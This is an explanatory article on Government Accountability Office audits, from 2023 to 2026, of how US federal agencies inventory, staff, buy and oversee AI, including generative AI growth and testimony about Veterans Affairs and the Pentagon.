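Wright does not appear to have testified to Congress about AI again after June 2022, but she jointly led several of GAO's later audits of how agencies manage it. Many of these audits start from the agencies' AI inventories, so errors in the inventories carry over into the findings.

### Errors in the inventories

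Kevin Walsh led GAO's December 2023 audit, *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, which produced 35 recommendations. His team examined the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 CFO Act agencies, excluding the Department of Defense, which GAO had recently audited separately. They compared the inventory data with federal instructions and checked whether agencies had met other AI requirements, such as planning for annual updates.

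Twenty agencies listed a total of about 1,200 AI use cases, and three said they had none. Only about 200 of the 1,200 were in operation, and most of the others were still plans. Five of the 20 inventories were complete, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate data. Some left out the stage of development, so readers could not tell whether a system was in use or only planned. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

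This kind of check catches errors in an agency's entries but is less likely to catch a system the agency left out, which was the problem GAO found with facial recognition in 2021.

In 15 of its 35 recommendations, GAO asked agencies to correct their AI inventories. In ten, it asked for plans to either retire AI applications or make them consistent with the principles in Executive Order 13960. In four, it asked departments to review their authority to regulate AI and send OMB a plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had not told agencies which of them had to write such plans, and it rejected GAO's recommendation that it do so. That was one of six recommendations on government-wide tasks, which GAO made to this office, OMB and OPM.

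In its status notes from mid-2024, GAO listed four of the recommendations as implemented, none of which concerned an inventory. Two were for OPM and dealt with job rotations, and a third was for the Department of Transportation and dealt with its plan on AI regulation. In the fourth, GAO had asked OMB to publish a roadmap for its AI guidance. OMB objected that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already addressed this, and GAO agreed and closed the recommendation in July 2024. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, so the remedy may no longer be in place.

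Agencies explained the inventory delays in different ways. The Treasury said in June 2024 that it was waiting for OMB's final instructions. Transportation sent GAO an inventory based on the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its list but did not send a copy.

### Counting the AI workforce

The December 2023 audit also covered OPM's duties under the AI in Government Act. GAO recommended that OPM do three things:

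- create or update an occupational series, the category in which the government classifies a type of job, to cover AI work
- estimate how many AI-related positions each agency has
- forecast the number of employees in those positions two and five years ahead.

OPM agreed in part. By May 2024 it had produced the estimate and the forecast but had not dealt with the occupational series. This weakens both the estimate and the forecast, because without a common category agencies may count different people as AI staff, and the forecast is hard to check against later hiring.

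OPM did better on rotation programs, which move staff temporarily between agencies. In February 2024 it published a list of existing programs and recommended ways to use them to bring in AI expertise.

### Homeland Security's cybersecurity entries

Wright and Walsh jointly led GAO's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), which examined the cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory. The department had listed two uses, but its officials told the auditors that one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory but did not confirm that they were AI.

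Wright discussed the error in a 2024 radio interview with Federal News Network. She said the mislabeled system had a predictive modeling component but "certainly was not AI". The host, Tom Temin, asked whether the department had used the label to show that it was doing something with AI. Wright instead said she thought the error came from the rush to submit inventories and a lack of technical background among the people submitting them. This is best read as her impression rather than an audit finding.

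Temin also asked whether the problem might be systemic. Wright said only that it raised the question of whether agencies should do more checking. Her caution was justified, since her team had examined only two of the 21 entries in the department's 2022 inventory. Walsh's audit, which Wright credited to "another team", is better evidence that the problem went beyond one department.

The remaining entry was Automated PII Detection, a tool for preventing the unnecessary sharing of personally identifiable information. GAO tested it against 11 practices from the AI accountability framework it had published in 2021. Wright told Federal News Network that this was GAO's first attempt to apply the framework.

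The department had fully adopted four of the practices and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data was reliable. GAO considers both essential to a model's accuracy. The department lacked evidence it would need to show that the tool worked well, though GAO did not report that the tool was making mistakes.

GAO made eight recommendations, and the department agreed to all of them. Many were for better documentation, which Wright said matters because the people working on these projects change. She added that GAO had published its own inventory of about eight use cases. One is organizing large volumes of text, such as public comments on regulations.

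### Thirteen requirements met

Seven months after the Homeland Security report, GAO published a much more favorable one, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024). Walsh's team assessed 13 requirements of Executive Order 14110 and found that the responsible offices had met all of them.

This is consistent with the December 2023 audit, because the auditors were testing different tasks and mostly different offices. They chose requirements from the order that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had a clear deliverable. Nearly all of these fell to central offices. For example, the White House had to set up an AI council and a task force on hiring, and OMB had to issue guidance. None of the 13 requirements called for a department to correct its inventory.

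Some of the tasks were also easy to complete. OPM had to "consider" a special hiring authority, and a board that funds technology projects had to "consider" giving priority to AI. GAO also marked the General Services Administration's framework for clearing new cloud technology as fully implemented, although it was due in January 2024 and came out on June 27.

OMB's guidance satisfied the executive order, but in May 2024 GAO judged that OMB had only partly met the AI in Government Act, which also required a template for agencies' plans.

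OMB also convened the required council of chief AI officers, but GAO did not assess how well individual officers do their jobs. Their decisions have become more important since OMB's April 2025 memorandum, which made them responsible for tracking "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A chief AI officer can waive some of the safeguards on such a system after a written risk assessment but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

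### The growth of generative AI

Wright and Walsh led GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, published in July 2025. They selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using or planning to use generative AI, so the results do not represent the whole government. They counted use cases at 11 of them. The twelfth, the Department of Defense, is exempt from some of the inventory requirements.

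The 11 agencies reported 571 AI use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI accounted for nearly half of that increase, rising from 32 use cases to 282. The 2023 total is not directly comparable to the 1,200 use cases of fiscal year 2022, because the earlier count covered 20 agencies.

About 61% of the generative AI use cases supported agencies' internal work, such as writing, searching for information and summarizing reports. US Customs and Border Protection listed a coding assistant for its software developers. Another 15% were for government services, including a system for translating immigration documents, and 9% were for health and medicine. The Department of Health and Human Services had developed a tool that extracts information from publications to find polio outbreaks in places thought to be free of the disease.

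These numbers measure agencies' interest in generative AI better than their use of it. In 2024, 84 of the 282 generative AI use cases had only a documented need and some high-level requirements, and agencies were still buying or developing another 75. The remaining 123 include systems being tested, in operation or retired.

GAO also found duplicate entries and empty fields in the data but judged the inventories reliable enough for a general overview. Wright and Walsh's team identified the generative AI entries from their names and summaries, then asked each agency to check the results. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not reply in time, so GAO used its own count for that agency. Changes in the instructions also affected the totals. The Department of Energy and NASA reported fewer use cases in 2024, which their officials attributed to a clearer definition of research and development.

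Officials at all 12 agencies, including Defense, described what was holding them back.

| Obstacle | Agencies reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal policy | 10 | VA said privacy policy can stop it from sharing information with other agencies |
| Technical resources | 8 | Defense and NASA lacked the computing power for some advanced research |
| Funding | 7 | Commerce had to weigh AI against other technology upgrades |
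| Hiring and training | 6 | NASA needed resources to set up training and keep it current |
| Outdated use policies | 6 | The General Services Administration said new tools may outpace its rules |
| Bias and false output | 5 | Officials cited answers that seem plausible but are false |
| Data security rules | 5 | Strict requirements may rule out research in some areas of an agency's work |
| Slow security approval of commercial products | 3 | The General Services Administration, NASA and VA reported delays |

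The table shows how many agencies raised each problem but not how serious it was. GAO supplemented the officials' accounts with published research but did not measure, for example, how many projects had stopped because of privacy policy.

The agencies responded mainly with rules and training. Eleven of the 12 had guidelines on appropriate use. All 12 trained staff to handle federal information properly when using generative AI and restricted its use in some way. Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, for instance, allowed employees to enter only public information into commercial tools. Several agencies drew on NIST's risk management framework, and OPM and Energy also used GAO's framework.

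Such measures can reduce the risk of leaks and misuse, but they do little about shortages of computing power or money, the most common complaints after those about federal policy. In one exception, the Department of Energy gave other agencies access to its supercomputers for generative AI research. Agencies could also address these shortages in the AI strategies that OMB required by September 2025, which had to include plans for infrastructure and staff.

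The report made no recommendations but noted that nine of the agencies it covered, including VA, still had not carried out the inventory recommendations from December 2023.

### Harris's testimony on Veterans Affairs

Carol Harris, a director in Walsh's Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, presented the July findings to a House Veterans' Affairs subcommittee on September 15, 2025. In her written statement, *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*, Harris (2025) drew on existing GAO work, as Wright had in 2022. She focused on the July report's findings about VA, including its trouble with privacy policy, funding, hiring and slow approvals.

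Harris also cited older findings that were less encouraging. VA had prepared and published an AI inventory, planned for updates and named an official responsible for AI, but it had not corrected the inventory's contents as GAO had recommended. It also had 26 other open recommendations on managing its information technology. Harris suggested that VA combine GAO's accountability framework with sound technology management.

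Tom Barrett, the Michigan Republican who chaired the subcommittee, cited the July report's 200-plus VA use cases as a sign that the department was among the most active adopters of AI. The comparison was fair, although the inventory includes planned uses. But Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, the senior Democrat, said that the hearing felt like "a distraction" while VA was "struggling with the basics". She pointed out that VA's technology office intended to cut at least 20% of its staff, according to the hearing record, *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025).

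The witnesses also gave different figures for VA's AI use cases, mainly for 2023. Harris wrote that VA had reported 40 in 2023 and 229 in 2024. Charles Worthington, VA's chief AI officer and chief technology officer, told the subcommittee that the 2024 inventory had 227, "nearly 100 more than the previous year". That would put the 2023 total at about 130, more than three times GAO's number. He may have been using a different version of the inventory from the one VA sent to OMB.

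If VA had about 130 use cases in 2023, the total for the 11 agencies would have grown by about two-thirds, rather than nearly doubling as GAO reported in its headline finding.

### Inventories in 2026

GAO found that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024. The agency released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The inventory listed seven use cases, which officials told GAO were "not close to full implementation". The agency was one of the 23 in the December 2023 audit but received none of the audit's 35 recommendations.

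In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. GAO had asked for this in December 2023, so agencies have probably now carried out more than four of the recommendations. The department posted a further update in July, months after OMB's April 3 deadline, according to FedScoop.

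Even a complete entry can give the public very little information. The inventory lists Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE uses to send facial images and fingerprints to matching systems run by CBP. ICE states that it does not test or evaluate the matching models. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered that it had "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results or error rate. Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in the online journal *Just Security* that such entries do not let the public judge a system's risks.

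EconoTimes also reports that the department's inspector general found 66 use cases that the department had kept out of the public inventory without a formal justification.

### Buying AI

Agencies sometimes acquire AI without asking for it. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), an April report led by Wright and William Russell, examined this purchase and 12 others. Such additions can bring new features quickly, but if the contract has no terms on AI, the agency risks unexpected costs and a model that becomes less reliable over time.

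The 13 purchases were at Defense, Homeland Security, VA and the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and also interviewed officials at Commerce. Officials at all five agencies reported a shortage of technical experts, trouble securing rights to data, and purchasing procedures too slow for AI. VA leaders said a standard contract could take two years to award.

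Mistakes made before signing a contract were hard to correct. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool that assesses disaster damage but did not obtain certain data rights, so it could not share the results with state and other federal partners. For another project, the agency saved time by using an existing contract but then found that it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award.

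Other agencies could learn from these cases, and OMB wants agencies to share such lessons through an online repository. Officials at the four purchasing agencies told GAO that they were not ready to contribute because their policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. The sample was too small to show how common each problem is across the government, but the finding about missing policies applies to the four agencies themselves.

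### Oversight at the Pentagon

The Department of Defense reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is in charge of both developing AI and overseeing its responsible use. The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed, which makes oversight harder to staff and defend.

In October 2026, GAO reported staffing and coordination problems in the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO recommended that the chief officer address the workforce needs and define roles and meeting frequency for the forum where the department's components discuss responsible AI. It also suggested that Congress consider requiring the department to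 carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.
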